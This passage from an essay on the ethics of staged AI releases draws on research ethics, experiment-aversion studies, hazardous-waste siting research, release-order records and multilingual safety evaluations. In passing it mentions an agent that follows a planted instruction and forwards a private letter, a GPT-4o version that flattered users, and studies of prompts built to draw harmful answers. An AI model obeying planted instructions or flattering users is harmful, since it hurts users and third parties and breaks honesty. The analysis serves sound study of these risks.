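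A more careful release can come closer to meeting several of these conditions. Anthropic's Chrome pilot came close to meeting conditions 5, 10 and 13 for its subscribers, because it was small and they had volunteered after specific warnings. But Anthropic still decided alone when to expand, and the people the subscribers corresponded with were no better informed.

A release that fails three of the conditions is not necessarily wrong. Van de Poel describes the conditions as obligations that hold unless stronger moral reasons override them, and he warns against using them as a checklist. A developer could argue that waiting for a public body to approve each update would delay urgent repairs. That delay is a moral reason against waiting, but losing customers to a rival is not obviously a moral reason.

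Doorn, Spruit and Robaey (2016), in *Editors’ Overview*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, report a stricter view from Jan Bergen, who holds that experimenters must be able to stop an experiment and undo its consequences. On that view, compensation could not replace reversal, although condition 16 allows this, and a release that might lead to someone's death would not meet the requirement however small the first group was.

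### Drug trials and the fair selection of subjects

*New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), a blog post about van de Poel's framework, asks why Apple could launch the iPhone with so little scrutiny when a new cancer drug would have needed about a decade of trials. Drug trials look much like staged release, because a new drug usually goes to a few dozen closely monitored people, then to hundreds, then often to thousands.

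The staged release of AI models differs from drug trials mainly in who controls the steps. A drug company needs an ethics committee's approval to test a drug on people and, in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's approval to sell it. An AI developer can usually move from one stage to the next without outside approval.

Even a drug trial with thousands of people can miss a rare side effect, so the first patients to take an approved drug also bear some residual risk. But outsiders have already examined the evidence, and the patients usually have a doctor who can watch for trouble.

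Researchers must also select their subjects fairly. The Common Rule calls for "equitable selection" because researchers had often used people who were easy to reach or poorly placed to refuse, such as prisoners and poor hospital patients. The Helsinki Declaration permits research on a vulnerable group only if that group stands to benefit, and it says that groups underrepresented in research should have appropriate access to it. Fair selection protects people both from bearing too much of the burden of research and from being excluded, which would leave researchers ignorant of how a treatment affects them.

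AI developers also choose people who are easy to reach, but when they start with their most expensive subscription plan, these are mostly people with money. Exploitation is therefore less of a worry than it was in the prison studies, but exclusion is more of one, because developers learn little about everyone else from a trial among wealthy volunteers. Protecting vulnerable people can also conflict with including them. If OpenAI had kept people in distress out of its test of the flattering GPT-4o, it would have protected them for a few days and learned nothing about the users it most needed to understand. Extra protection during the trial, which condition 14 also allows, would have served them better.

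Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, show how a developer can overlook selection altogether. They represent the value of a test as

value = expected information gained − expected ethical harm − expected cost,

where the ethical harm is a weighted sum of different kinds, such as loss of privacy and unfair treatment. The developer picks the test with the highest value. But expected harm is an average over people, so a test that will probably harm ten users scattered across the population scores the same as one that will probably harm ten users in a single town. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of 130 medical AI devices that US regulators had approved. For 93 of them, there was no sign that anyone had evaluated the device at more than one site. Even a regulator with long experience of trials had let through products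 that developers may have tested on a narrow group.

### A version for AI in schools

Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, including van de Poel, turned the sixteen conditions into four procedures that an ethics committee could use in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (2025). The procedures become stricter as the software takes over more from the teacher, on a scale from level 1, where the teacher does everything, to level 6, full automation.

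The first procedure is gradual testing, in which researchers try a prototype in a controlled setting, then run a field experiment, then repeat it with a representative sample of students. These stages are recommended at the lower levels and compulsory from level 4, where the teacher begins to hand over supervision. The second is the detection of side effects. At the lower levels students and teachers need an easy way to report problems, but from level 4 researchers must actively look for them. Under the third, researchers register in advance how they expect the software to work, who is responsible for what, and when they would stop.

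The fourth is democratic oversight. At level 2, an ordinary ethics committee and an advisory council that includes students and teachers are enough. From level 3, either body can refer a case to a public committee, and at level 6 it must. Dekker and colleagues take this from US biosafety rules, under which local committees can refer the riskiest proposals to a national body that holds public hearings. Someone would probably have to create such a public committee for AI in education.

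A consumer agent that books travel and answers email while its user sleeps would fall near the top of such a scale. By analogy, its developer would have to complete all three stages, including the representative sample, and a public committee would have to review the plan. Neither the dots launch nor the Chrome pilot came close to meeting these requirements. Dekker and colleagues also keep individual informed consent alongside public oversight, which is possible because a school knows who its students are. A company with registered users could also ask each of them for consent.

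They argue that research inside companies should meet the same ethical standards as university research, and they accept that strict rules might drive companies to more lenient countries. Their proposal was theoretical, but a follow-up, *Usable procedures for responsible experiments with artificial intelligence in education*, refined the procedures with 21 members of Dutch ethics boards over two rounds of feedback. This checked whether committees find the procedures workable but did not test whether they would prevent harm.

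### Whether every new product is an experiment

Critics object that the label "experiment" covers too much. Even a new bridge is experimental to some degree, as the textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* points out, and nobody wants a public vote on every bridge. The chapter answers that more experimental technologies deserve more scrutiny. Dekker and colleagues put this into practice with their levels. An AI developer might similarly need approval for a new kind of agent but not for a small correction to an old one.

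The philosopher Martin Peterson has opposed van de Poel's proposal since 2013. In his reply, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), van de Poel takes Peterson's worry to be that the approach would replace the old question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable. It need not replace that question, because someone can think that a chatbot is acceptable in itself and still object to a company's trying it first on people who never agreed. Peterson later criticised three possible motives for the proposal in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017).

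Kroes (2016) raises a different difficulty in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*. In a scientific experiment, the experimenter stands outside the system and controls it. When a technology enters society, nobody is in that position. This describes nuclear power well, but it fits a chatbot less well. The developer runs the model on its own machines, can assign users to versions at random and can withdraw a version overnight. It has more control than most experimenters outside a laboratory, but it is hardly detached, because its income depends on the result.

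No institution has formally tested the idea of treating technologies as continuing experiments, according to a chapter summary published by Oxford University Press for Peterson's ethics textbook. The case for the sixteen conditions therefore rests on the analogy with medicine rather than on a record of results.

### Whether research rules would block learning

The best-supported objection is that research rules might discourage companies from learning at all. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The decision was to give everyone policy A, to give everyone policy B, or to randomly assign people to A or B to see which worked better.

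In the first study, participants rated a hospital director's options for reducing infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Printing the precautions on doctors' badges scored 3.93 on average and displaying them on posters scored 4.35, but an experiment comparing the two scored only 2.74. The experiment was also less popular than either policy in most other settings. For self-driving car design, 11.5% of participants objected to one policy and 19% to the other, but 28% objected to the experiment. For retirement plans, the figures were 19.4%, 19.4% and 36.8%. Basic income was the exception, with similar reactions to both policies and the experiment. Health workers reacted much as the public did.

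In the four experiments where the researchers classified participants' explanations of their ratings, 18% of those who read about a random test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a universal policy made this complaint, although nobody in those stories had consented either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%. An experiment that hands out the two desserts at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments. When they reanalysed seven of the scenarios using an estimate of each person's less favoured policy, the experiments scored 3.48 and the less favoured policies scored 3.44.

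In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less, though 37% ranked the experiment best, compared with 44% who ranked it worst. The exception was self-driving cars, the scenario closest to an AI release, where more people ranked the experiment best than worst.

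Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, questioned how widely experiment aversion holds. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that her team had reproduced the effect in an exact replication, and that the team's six altered versions had changed too many things at once to show why it sometimes disappeared. The effect seems real, but it depends on the setting and on what people know about the alternatives.

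People can object to going first without being inconsistent. Meyer and colleagues chose pairs of policies that were about equally acceptable, so nobody in the experiment had a known disadvantage. In a staged release, the first group gets a less tested system than the second, and the second benefits from what happens to the first. A person could approve of every experiment in Meyer's studies and still think this arrangement unfair.

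The findings do show a danger in rules that cover only what a company calls an experiment. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies found it easier to introduce uncertain programmes on a large scale than to phase them in so that researchers could study them. An AI developer under such rules might likewise skip the small first group and release to everyone, which in the two-stage example did about fifty times as much harm. The developer would not escape Van de Poel's conditions this way, because he counts a release to everyone as an experiment too, and it would fail condition 5.

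## What research on hazardous sites found, and how far it applies to AI

Van de Poel asks for a fair distribution of hazards and benefits but does not define one. Hazardous waste researchers have argued about the same problem since the early 1980s and have decades of records showing who lived beside the waste.

One of the first disputes began in North Carolina in 1978, when someone illegally dumped PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, along 241 miles of road. The state needed somewhere to bury the contaminated soil. According to *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills* (1983), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, officials considered more than 90 locations and narrowed them to two they judged essentially equivalent, in Chatham County and Warren County. Chatham County would not sell its site and the state had no power to take it, so the state chose Warren County, where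 60% of residents were Black, and held a public hearing there to tell people about the choice. Opponents sued and lost. In the last case, the court found that race was not an issue because nobody in the earlier hearings and lawsuits had suggested that it motivated the choice. The court added that the state had picked the county mainly because the site was available.

### Why a low total may not be enough

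The sociologist Robert Bullard argued that cases like this follow a pattern, and Saha and Mohai (2005), in *Historical Context and Hazardous Waste Facility Siting*, summarise his reasoning. Affluent white communities have the power to block unwanted facilities, so the proposals move to places where opposition will be weaker. Poor and minority communities have few representatives in the companies and agencies that choose the sites, and the promise of jobs and tax revenue can weaken their opposition further. The hazard therefore follows what Bullard calls the "path of least political resistance", even if nobody involved in the decision is hostile to the people who end up living near it.

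The Warren County landfill probably reduced the total danger, because contaminated soil is safer buried than beside a public road. Bullard objects to how the benefits and risks were distributed. All of North Carolina got cleaner roads, but the landfill went to one county that lacked the power to refuse it.

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette puts the objection more generally, as the principle of prima facie political equality. A review of her book *Environmental Justice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes her for never stating the principle clearly, but describes two parts of it. One part concerns participation in decisions, and the other concerns how society divides benefits and burdens. The second part presumes that equality is defensible and that "only different or unequal treatment requires justification". "Prima facie" means that a good enough reason can override the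 presumption.

This principle separates whether to release a system in stages from who should get it first, two questions that developers tend to answer together. Lower total harm is a good reason for letting some people have a system before others, but a developer needs a further reason for choosing the thousand subscribers on a particular plan, such as that they volunteered, can easily absorb a loss, or were chosen by lottery. Shrader-Frechette means equality of treatment under the law, which binds governments, whereas a company can ordinarily sell to whomever it likes. Her principle therefore applies more directly to what governments allow than to what a company decides.

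*Human Rights and Duties to Alleviate Environmental Injustice* (Shrader-Frechette, 2007) also argues that people who have gained from institutions that help cause serious environmental injustice should stop taking part in them or make up for it by helping to reform them. Later users of an AI system benefit similarly from what happened to the early cohort. But Shrader-Frechette's definition of such injustice covers only pollution that threatens life or does serious harm, so an early user's deleted inbox would not count.

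The political theorist David Schlosberg looks at what produces an unfair distribution. He argues that environmental justice requires recognition and participation as well as fair distribution, and that a failure in one tends to cause failures in the others. Officials who don't think a group's interests matter will leave its members out of the decision, and people who are left out are more likely to get the hazard. He later added capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, so that a community also suffers an injustice when pollution destroys its ability to live a healthy life. The subscribers' correspondents in the Chrome pilot fit the first part of this account well, because they got neither recognition nor a say.

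*Locally Undesirable Land Uses in Minority Neighborhoods* (1994), by the law professor Vicki Been, shows that an unfair share is harder to measure than it looks. Been compares two possible sites, one with 5,000 residents, 12% of them people of colour, and another with 1,000 residents, 20% of them people of colour. If the national share is 12%, most studies would call choosing the second site disproportionate, even though it would expose 200 people of colour rather than 600. Anyone who cared only about totals would choose the smaller community, and would choose it again for the next facility. Similarly, an AI developer who always picks the smallest group that can reveal a fault could repeatedly expose the same people to risk.

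### The early studies

Politicians asked for the 1983 GAO study after the protests in Warren County. It covered the four hazardous waste landfills in eight southeastern states that were not attached to an industrial plant. Black people were the majority in three of the four census areas containing the landfills (90%, 66% and 52%). In each of the four areas, at least 26% of residents were poor. Four landfills are too few to establish a pattern, and GAO did not examine why the sites were chosen or who lived there when they were chosen.

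The United Church of Christ, which had joined the Warren County protests, then paid for the first national study. The study, *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987), compared communities with and without commercial hazardous waste facilities, which treat, store or bury other people's waste for a fee. Minorities made up on average 12% of the population in communities with no facility, 24% in those with one, and 38% in those with either one of the five largest landfills or more than one facility. Race predicted the location of facilities better than any other variable the researchers tested, including income and home values. The difference was much smaller for abandoned toxic sites. Been points out that 56.3% of people of colour and 53.6% of white people lived in communities with such sites.

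In the 1990s several academic teams found far less disparity than the 1987 study, which had used zip code areas. *Hazardous Waste Facilities* (Fraser, Weber, Calabrese and colleagues, 1994) used census tracts, which are smaller and average about 4,000 inhabitants, and found no consistent difference between tracts with and without a facility. *Which came first, people or pollution?* (Mohai and Saha, 2015), a review of research that followed neighbourhoods over time, describes two national studies with similar results. One of them, by Been and Francis Gupta in 1997, found no significant evidence that a tract's share of African Americans affected its chance of getting a facility, and found that poorer tracts were less likely to get one.

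The pattern Bullard described does not hold for every kind of unwanted facility. GAO's *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995) looked at who lived within a mile of municipal landfills, which take ordinary rubbish. At fewer than half of the landfills, the share of minorities or of low-income people was higher than in the rest of the county.

### How tracts hid the people next door

Most of the disagreement about hazardous waste came from how researchers counted a facility's neighbours. The tract studies counted everyone in the facility's tract and no one in any other tract. This wrongly included some people and excluded others. Tracts with facilities ranged from 0.07 to 7,521 square miles, and most residents of the largest ones lived nowhere near the waste. A circle with a radius of 3 km would cover less than 0.2% of the largest tract. Facilities also tended to be near tract boundaries,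 with 49% within a quarter of a mile of one and 71% within half a mile. People just across the boundary could live closer to the waste than most residents of the facility's tract, but researchers put them in the comparison group.

Suppose a facility stands at the edge of a tract whose 4,000 residents are 20% people of colour. Across the road are two more tracts of 4,000 residents, each 60% people of colour. Researchers who count only the facility's own tract as its neighbourhood would report that 20% of the neighbours are people of colour, while those who count all three tracts would report 47%.

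Only one landfill in the 1983 study was in a census area without a Black majority. That area, in South Carolina, was 38% Black, but the three other areas with borders within about four miles of the landfill were 92%, 74% and 69% Black. The four areas combined were 65% Black.

*Toxic Wastes and Race at Twenty* (Bullard, Mohai and colleagues, 2007), a second report for the United Church of Christ, tested both methods on the same 413 facilities using the same 1990 census. People of colour were 27.9% of residents in tracts with a facility and 24.4% in tracts without one. When the researchers instead combined all tracts that lay at least half within 3 km of a facility, people of colour were 46.5% of residents in those tracts and 23.6% elsewhere. The change of method alone widened the gap from 3.5 percentage points to 23.

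In the 2000 census data, people of colour made up 56% of the nine million people living within 3 km of a facility and 30% of the population elsewhere. Where several facilities were close together, they made up 69%. A campaigning church sponsored the report and some of its authors were prominent in the movement, but a change of method explains the new result better than bias does. Fraser and colleagues had attributed the earlier findings to people on the outskirts of the zip code areas. Both sides therefore knew that minorities lived around the host tracts more than inside them, but disagreed about whether those people were near enough to matter. Other studies had found effects on health, property values and quality of life at distances of around 3 km, which supports counting these residents, though living near a facility does not show that a person was harmed by it.

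### Who was there when the waste arrived

Data from a single date cannot show whether companies put waste facilities near minorities or minorities moved in later, perhaps because the waste had made housing cheaper. In a companion study to their review, Mohai and Saha (2015) looked at the 319 facilities that companies opened from 1966 to 1995. They sorted the facilities by opening date into six five-year groups, drew a circle with a 3 km radius around each facility, and used the census nearest to its opening date to estimate who lived inside. When a circle covered only part of a census tract's area, they counted the same fraction of the tract's population.

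In every group of facilities, white people's share of the population was already lower inside the circles than outside when the facilities opened. The gap was largest for facilities that opened around 1980 and smaller for those that opened around 1990. It usually widened after the opening, but white residents had already been leaving and Hispanic and Asian residents arriving before then, in some groups for a decade or two. The number of Black residents changed little. Nearly all of these patterns disappeared when the analysis used host tracts instead of circles.

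Mohai and Saha then tested whether race still mattered after controlling for property values, education and occupation. For facilities that opened from 1981 to 1985, their results imply that a tract where half the residents were Black had about 2.6 times the odds of being near a new facility as an otherwise similar tract with no Black residents. With the same controls, a larger Black share did not raise the odds before 1976, and in the 1990s only the Asian and Pacific Islander share did. But in five of the six periods, the share of at least one minority group predicted where facilities went.

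The evidence for unequal siting is therefore strong, but the study has limits. It included only facilities still operating in 1999, so it missed any that residents had closed. It also had no data on how companies chose sites or how strongly residents opposed them, so weak resistance can only be inferred from who lived there. Earlier work by the same researchers makes that inference more plausible. Saha and Mohai found no significant disparities in Michigan for facilities that opened before 1970, when few Americans worried about hazardous waste and hardly anyone opposed a new site. Disparities appeared once people had learned to fear the waste and begun to organise against new sites, whereas cheap land and racial prejudice had existed all along.

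In 1994 President Clinton ordered US federal agencies to take account of environmental justice. Bullard and colleagues asked Congress in 2007 to turn the order into law, but it did not, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That March the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would close its environmental justice offices. The courts offer limited help too. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, people who sue under the main civil rights law on federally funded programmes have had to prove that discrimination was intentional. They could rarely prove this about a hazard that was placed where resistance was weakest, and the law would be even less use to someone who objected to the order in which a company released its software.

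### The same mistake with AI users

A developer that reports one rate of harm for all its users can hide a disparity between groups, as averages over large census tracts did in the research on hazardous sites. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and harms 1,000 of them a year, or 1 in 100,000. If 500 of those harmed are among the 1 million people who use it in one language, their rate is 1 in 2,000, and the rate for everyone else is 1 in 198,000. The average is correct, but it is about twice the risk that most users face and one-fiftieth of the risk for people using that language.

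The boundary error also has a counterpart in AI. Developers keep records by account, and harm can fall outside an account just as it can fall outside a tract. If an agent follows a planted instruction and forwards a private letter from the user's sister, the sister is harmed but is not the account holder. A count of harmed users would omit her, and a study comparing users with everyone else would classify her as unexposed.

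Dividing users into smaller groups can produce false alarms. If a developer compares 100 equally safe groups and flags any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, it will flag about five of them. It should therefore choose the groups before it sees the results. The waste researchers also built their circles from different units, such as tracts and zip code areas, to see whether the answer stayed roughly the same. A developer could do a similar check.

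### Cheap land, weak resistance and discrimination

Mohai and Saha's review gives three explanations for unequal siting. The economic one is that companies want cheap land near roads and workers, and poor people live where land is cheap. An AI developer with similar motives would launch first where doing so costs least and earns most, usually among existing customers who pay well and speak a language its staff know. Richer users would therefore get the early release first. But a safety test in a language with few speakers costs about as much as one in English and protects fewer paying customers, so the same motive would leave some poorer users with a less tested system long after the early release ended.

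If political resistance matters most, we would expect releases to come later in countries whose regulators can delay them, developers to switch new features on by default for people who seldom object, and repairs to come sooner for users who can make trouble. The late arrival of dots in Europe fits this explanation, but it also fits the economic one, because regulatory approval costs money. Repairs would provide a better test. If developers regularly fix faults that affect well-organised groups before other faults that are equally harmful and equally expensive to fix, cost cannot be the reason.

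Discrimination can be deliberate, or it can be what Mohai and Saha call a "side-effect", in which discrimination by one institution leads to unequal results in another. In the early and middle 20th century, zoning and property rules confined Black families to districts next to industry. A company that later built in an industrial zone without considering race would still tend to build beside them. An AI developer inherits earlier exclusions in a similar way, through the text it trains on and the people it hires as testers. If this explanation is right, safety should differ between groups who pay the same price and live under the same laws. If the gaps disappeared among users with the same plan, country and language, it would be harder to argue that the developer discriminates, though earlier discrimination might still explain who could afford the plan.

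Mohai and Saha warn that the three explanations overlap, and that land is often cheap because of past discrimination. For the releases described so far, the economic explanation fits best. Claude for Chrome and dots, both new agents, went first to subscribers on expensive plans rather than to poor people, so siting research is a weak guide to who joins a paid preview. It is more useful for asking who remains exposed after the preview, and who was exposed without joining.

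### How AI releases differ from landfills

Communities near landfills take on other people's waste, whereas AI users get a useful service. This difference matters a great deal for whether the system should exist, and it means that many early users benefit on balance, even with the risk. It matters less for who should go first, because later users get the same service, or a better one, at lower risk. Third parties may get no benefit. Landfills could also bring jobs and tax revenue. The United Church of Christ worried that communities with high unemployment would accept a hazard for these benefits, and a community's willingness to accept an offer doesn't show that the offer is fair.

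Software also has no fixed location, so researchers cannot draw a 3 km circle around it, and its risks need not concentrate in one neighbourhood. But Bullard's argument requires only that somebody chooses who is exposed and that people differ in their power to refuse. Risks can also concentrate among subscribers to one plan or speakers of one language, as they do when the same million users always get new releases first. The lack of a shared location also makes it harder for people to object together. People in Warren County knew their neighbours and could block a road together, and police made more than 500 arrests. The thousand people in the Chrome pilot had no obvious way to find one another, and their correspondents did not know there was anything to object to.

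The difference that most favours developers is that they can withdraw a system remotely. The facilities in Mohai and Saha's study that opened in the late 1960s were still operating three decades later, while OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. A bad choice of early cohort therefore need not last, which makes an unfair release a smaller wrong than an unfair landfill. But withdrawal has to wait until the developer notices the fault and decides to act. Nobody in the early cohort can order it, and that kind of control might have made landfills less unfair to their neighbours too.

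Finally, people choose to use AI systems, whereas nobody in Warren County chose the landfill. Defenders of waste companies also appealed to choice, with an argument lawyers call "coming to the nuisance". They argued that people who move next to a facility for cheaper housing have accepted its drawbacks in exchange, so the company has not imposed anything on them.

To test this possibility, Been went back to two early studies and checked who lived near the sites when they opened. In the larger one, Bullard's study of waste sites in Houston, she found that the sites had been placed somewhat disproportionately in poor and Black areas, which then became poorer and more heavily Black. In the smaller one, the GAO's study of four landfills, she found no sign that people had come to the nuisance. Mohai and Saha's much larger study supports the second result, since it found that the population was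 already changing before the waste arrived. *Superfund taint and neighborhood change*, which follows seven contaminated sites on the federal clean-up list from 1970 to 2000, also finds little evidence that people came to the nuisance. The question is not fully settled, because changes in an area's population do not show why any particular family moved, and Depro, Timmins and O'Neil (2012), in *Meeting Urban Housing Needs*, attribute the mixed evidence to the models that researchers have traditionally used.

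Even people who move may have little choice about where they go. Mohai and Saha's review describes a 2014 study that followed individual households from 1991 to 2007. Among households that moved often, White households tended to reach less polluted areas each time, and Black households more polluted ones. Differences in income and education did not explain the gap, but discrimination by landlords, sellers and lenders could.

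Some AI users clearly do come to the nuisance. A subscriber who joined the Chrome pilot after reading Anthropic's warnings has a weaker complaint than anyone in Warren County, provided the warnings were clear enough for real consent. An employee whose company adopts an agent has less choice, like a tenant with few other places to live. Been's work also suggests that a fair initial distribution of risk may not last. If a developer chose its first users by lottery but later sold early versions at a discount, people with less money would gradually take on more of the risk, as they may have done around the Houston sites.

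Other people were exposed to a risk that arrived after they did. People who emailed the subscribers had been writing to the same inboxes for years before an agent could read them. Most of the people who used the flattering version of GPT-4o were already ChatGPT users, and had signed up when the chatbot was less flattering. Like a family living near a new landfill, they could leave, but they had not chosen the exposure.

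## Which users carry more of the risk

People can carry unequal shares of the residual risk because they differ in exposure, protection or ability to recover. Some use a new system earlier or more often than others. Some get weaker safeguards from the same system, for instance because it refuses fewer harmful requests in their language. Some lose more from the same fault because they have less money or fewer people to turn to. The thousand subscribers who tried Claude for Chrome were more exposed than anyone else, but they were probably well protected and well placed to recover.

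### Who goes first

Claude for Chrome and dots both went first to subscribers on expensive plans, and developers' own records show that this order is common. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Google's *Release Notes* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome release notes* (2025). OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT* and 9to5Mac cover the group chat pilot. Google's *Gemini Drops*, an undated list of new features, describes what appears to be the later free version of Personal Intelligence. The reason given for dots is the one Sam Altman gave Ortiz, and the date of its wider launch comes from OpenAI's announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

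| Release | First countries | First plans | Minimum age | Reason given for starting there | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go, a cheap plan (18 Aug 2025) | India | New plan | Not stated | None | Indonesia on 22 Sept; 98 countries by 30 Oct 2025 |
| Claude for Chrome (26 Aug 2025) | Not stated | Max, 1,000 people | Not stated | To learn, and to expand as safeguards improve | 10,000 Max users on 16 Sept 2025, later all of Max |
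| ChatGPT Pulse, a daily personal briefing (25 Sept 2025) | Not stated | Pro | Not stated | None, though OpenAI called it an early preview | Stayed on Pro; OpenAI announced its end in June 2026 |
| ChatGPT group chats (13 Nov 2025) | Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan | Free to Pro | Not stated | To use early feedback in improving and expanding it | Worldwide from 20 Nov 2025 |
| Health in ChatGPT (7 Jan 2026) | Supported countries, excluding most of Europe | Free to Pro, a small group | Not stated | To learn and refine | US adults on all these plans from 23 July 2026 |
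| Gemini Personal Intelligence, which reads a user's Google apps (20 Jan 2026) | US | Pro and Ultra | Not stated | None | Later free in the US |
| Advertisements in ChatGPT (9 Feb 2026) | US | Free and Go | 18 | To learn before expanding | Australia, Canada and New Zealand on 16 Apr; UK on 4 June 2026 |
| Finances in ChatGPT, which reads bank accounts (15 May 2026) | US | Pro | Not stated | None | Plus on 26 June and Free and Go on 2 Oct 2026, all in the US |
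| Gemini Spark, a personal agent (19 May 2026) | US, after trusted testers | Ultra | 18 | None | Ultra users in other supported countries, on Macs, from 30 June 2026 |
| OpenAI's dots (29 Sept 2026) | Supported countries, excluding most of Europe for Pro | Pro and Business Premium | 18 | Limited computing power, and to learn how people use them | Europe and the Plus plan on 2 Dec 2026 |

Six of the ten releases went first to people on expensive plans, and four began only in the United States. The group chat pilot also began in rich places. Only ChatGPT Go started in a poorer country, and it offered existing technology at a new price. These releases are not a random sample, since many other features reached every user of a plan at once, but they include most of the products that read private data or act for the user.

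Early access is partly something people buy. When Google introduced a $100-a-month version of its Ultra plan in May 2026, it listed "priority access" to its newest AI among the benefits. Each of Google's entries has a paragraph headed "Why", but these paragraphs explain what a feature is for, not why a particular group should get it first. The choice makes commercial sense, because agents are expensive to run and Ultra subscribers pay the most. It also largely spares poorer people the risks of early use, which fall on subscribers who can usually afford a loss and who get the benefits early too.

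Advertising followed the opposite pattern. OpenAI has shown advertisements only to adults on its free and cheapest plans, not to people on the Plus plan or above. During the US test, it kept advertisements out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. Advertisements are less hazardous than an agent with access to someone's inbox, but this rollout suggests that people on cheap plans sometimes get new features first. The order depends on which customers the developer wants a feature to earn money from.

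New models reach users much faster than new agents do. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 to free and paying users worldwide in a single gradual rollout. In October 2026, it gave GPT-6 to most paying users one day before it began giving it to everyone else. A day is hardly long enough to find a fault, let alone fix it, so almost everyone is in the first group to use a new underlying model. The paying users also got a different version, Sol, while people on the Free and Go plans got Luna, so whatever OpenAI learned from Sol's users that day was only indirect evidence about Luna.

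### More use at a lower price in India

ChatGPT Go cost ₹399 a month when it launched in India on 18 August 2025, much less than the $20 Plus plan. It gave subscribers more messages than the free plan, larger file uploads and a longer memory of past conversations. From 3 November, new users, free users and existing Go subscribers in India could get a free year of Go if they registered a credit card or an account with UPI, the country's instant payment system. The offer had ended by 21 January 2026.

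People in other countries already had the same technology, so Indians were not testing an unfinished model for everyone else. But a cheaper plan can still increase exposure by leading people to use the chatbot more. If each conversation carries the same small risk, someone who has three times as many conversations faces about three times the risk. A longer memory may also make a chatbot more useful and harder to give up. Those who accepted the offer got something valuable, so more risk does not by itself mean a worse deal.

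OpenAI introduced some of its safeguards for teenagers after it had begun offering a free year of Go in India. Parental controls became available worldwide on 29 September 2025, six weeks after Go's launch in India but before the free year. OpenAI started to estimate which users were under 18 on 20 January 2026, just as the free offer was ending. It published a teen safety plan specific to India in February, when the first people to accept the free year had been using it for three months. The plan would have been more useful before the promotion, which was likely to attract many teenagers. The delay was short compared with the year that subscribers received, though, and OpenAI's notes don't show how many teenagers joined or whether any came to harm in the meantime.

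### Protection in other languages

Indians on the Go plan may write in English, Hindi, Bengali or a mixture, and a model's safeguards may not work equally well in all of them. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) acknowledges that safety training rarely occurs outside English and, where it does, covers only a handful of languages with plenty of text to train on. Most safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The rest are mostly low-resource languages, with little text available for training and testing AI.

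The brief is mainly about weapons and cyberattacks, but it also describes a more general test. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and government bodies from several other countries translated more than 6,000 prompts covering five categories of harm into ten languages. Safeguards against deliberate attempts to get harmful answers were consistently the weakest, especially outside English. In some languages, including Japanese and Telugu, an automated judge disagreed substantially with human experts about which replies were harmful. A developer that relies on such a judge could therefore misjudge how safe its model is in the languages where it most needs an accurate assessment.

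Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, measured the gap for models that accept speech. They had 52 researchers in Europe adapt requests from existing safety tests and record some of them in their own voices, in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The requests concerned dangerous or criminal acts, self-harm and stereotypes about social groups, and were worded as an ordinary user might word them. The team gave the requests to eight models and used another model, GPT-5.5, to grade the replies, after checking its grades against human ones.

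The models gave unsafe replies to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% of those in other languages. Open models, which anyone can download, accounted for most of the difference. One of them, Voxtral, gave unsafe replies to as many as 28% of requests in Spanish and French, 15 percentage points more than in English. The three closed models gave unsafe replies to at most 3.1% of requests across all the languages. So a Spanish speaker's risk depends more on which model she uses than on her language. Open models are also harder to fix, because their developers cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

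All five languages have plenty of text to learn from, and Savoldi and colleagues warn that results may be worse in languages that don't. They also read the documents for 38 speech models and found that only 11 came with a safety evaluation that specified its languages, and only 3 had one that covered a language other than English.

A much larger study found that some models fail more often in English than in other languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 closed models in ten languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese, using 315 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Most of the models were run at four settings that control how varied their replies are, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, producing 1.9 million replies in all. For 22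 of the 61 configurations, the failure rate was highest in English.

Those 22 were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Claude, so they came from only three companies. OpenAI's GPT models were often weakest in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. Grok failed on 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali only because it had misunderstood the questions, and found that misunderstanding accounted for little of the difference. A second set of prompts also produced reversals in 22 of 53 configurations, but fewer of these were Grok and some were GPT.

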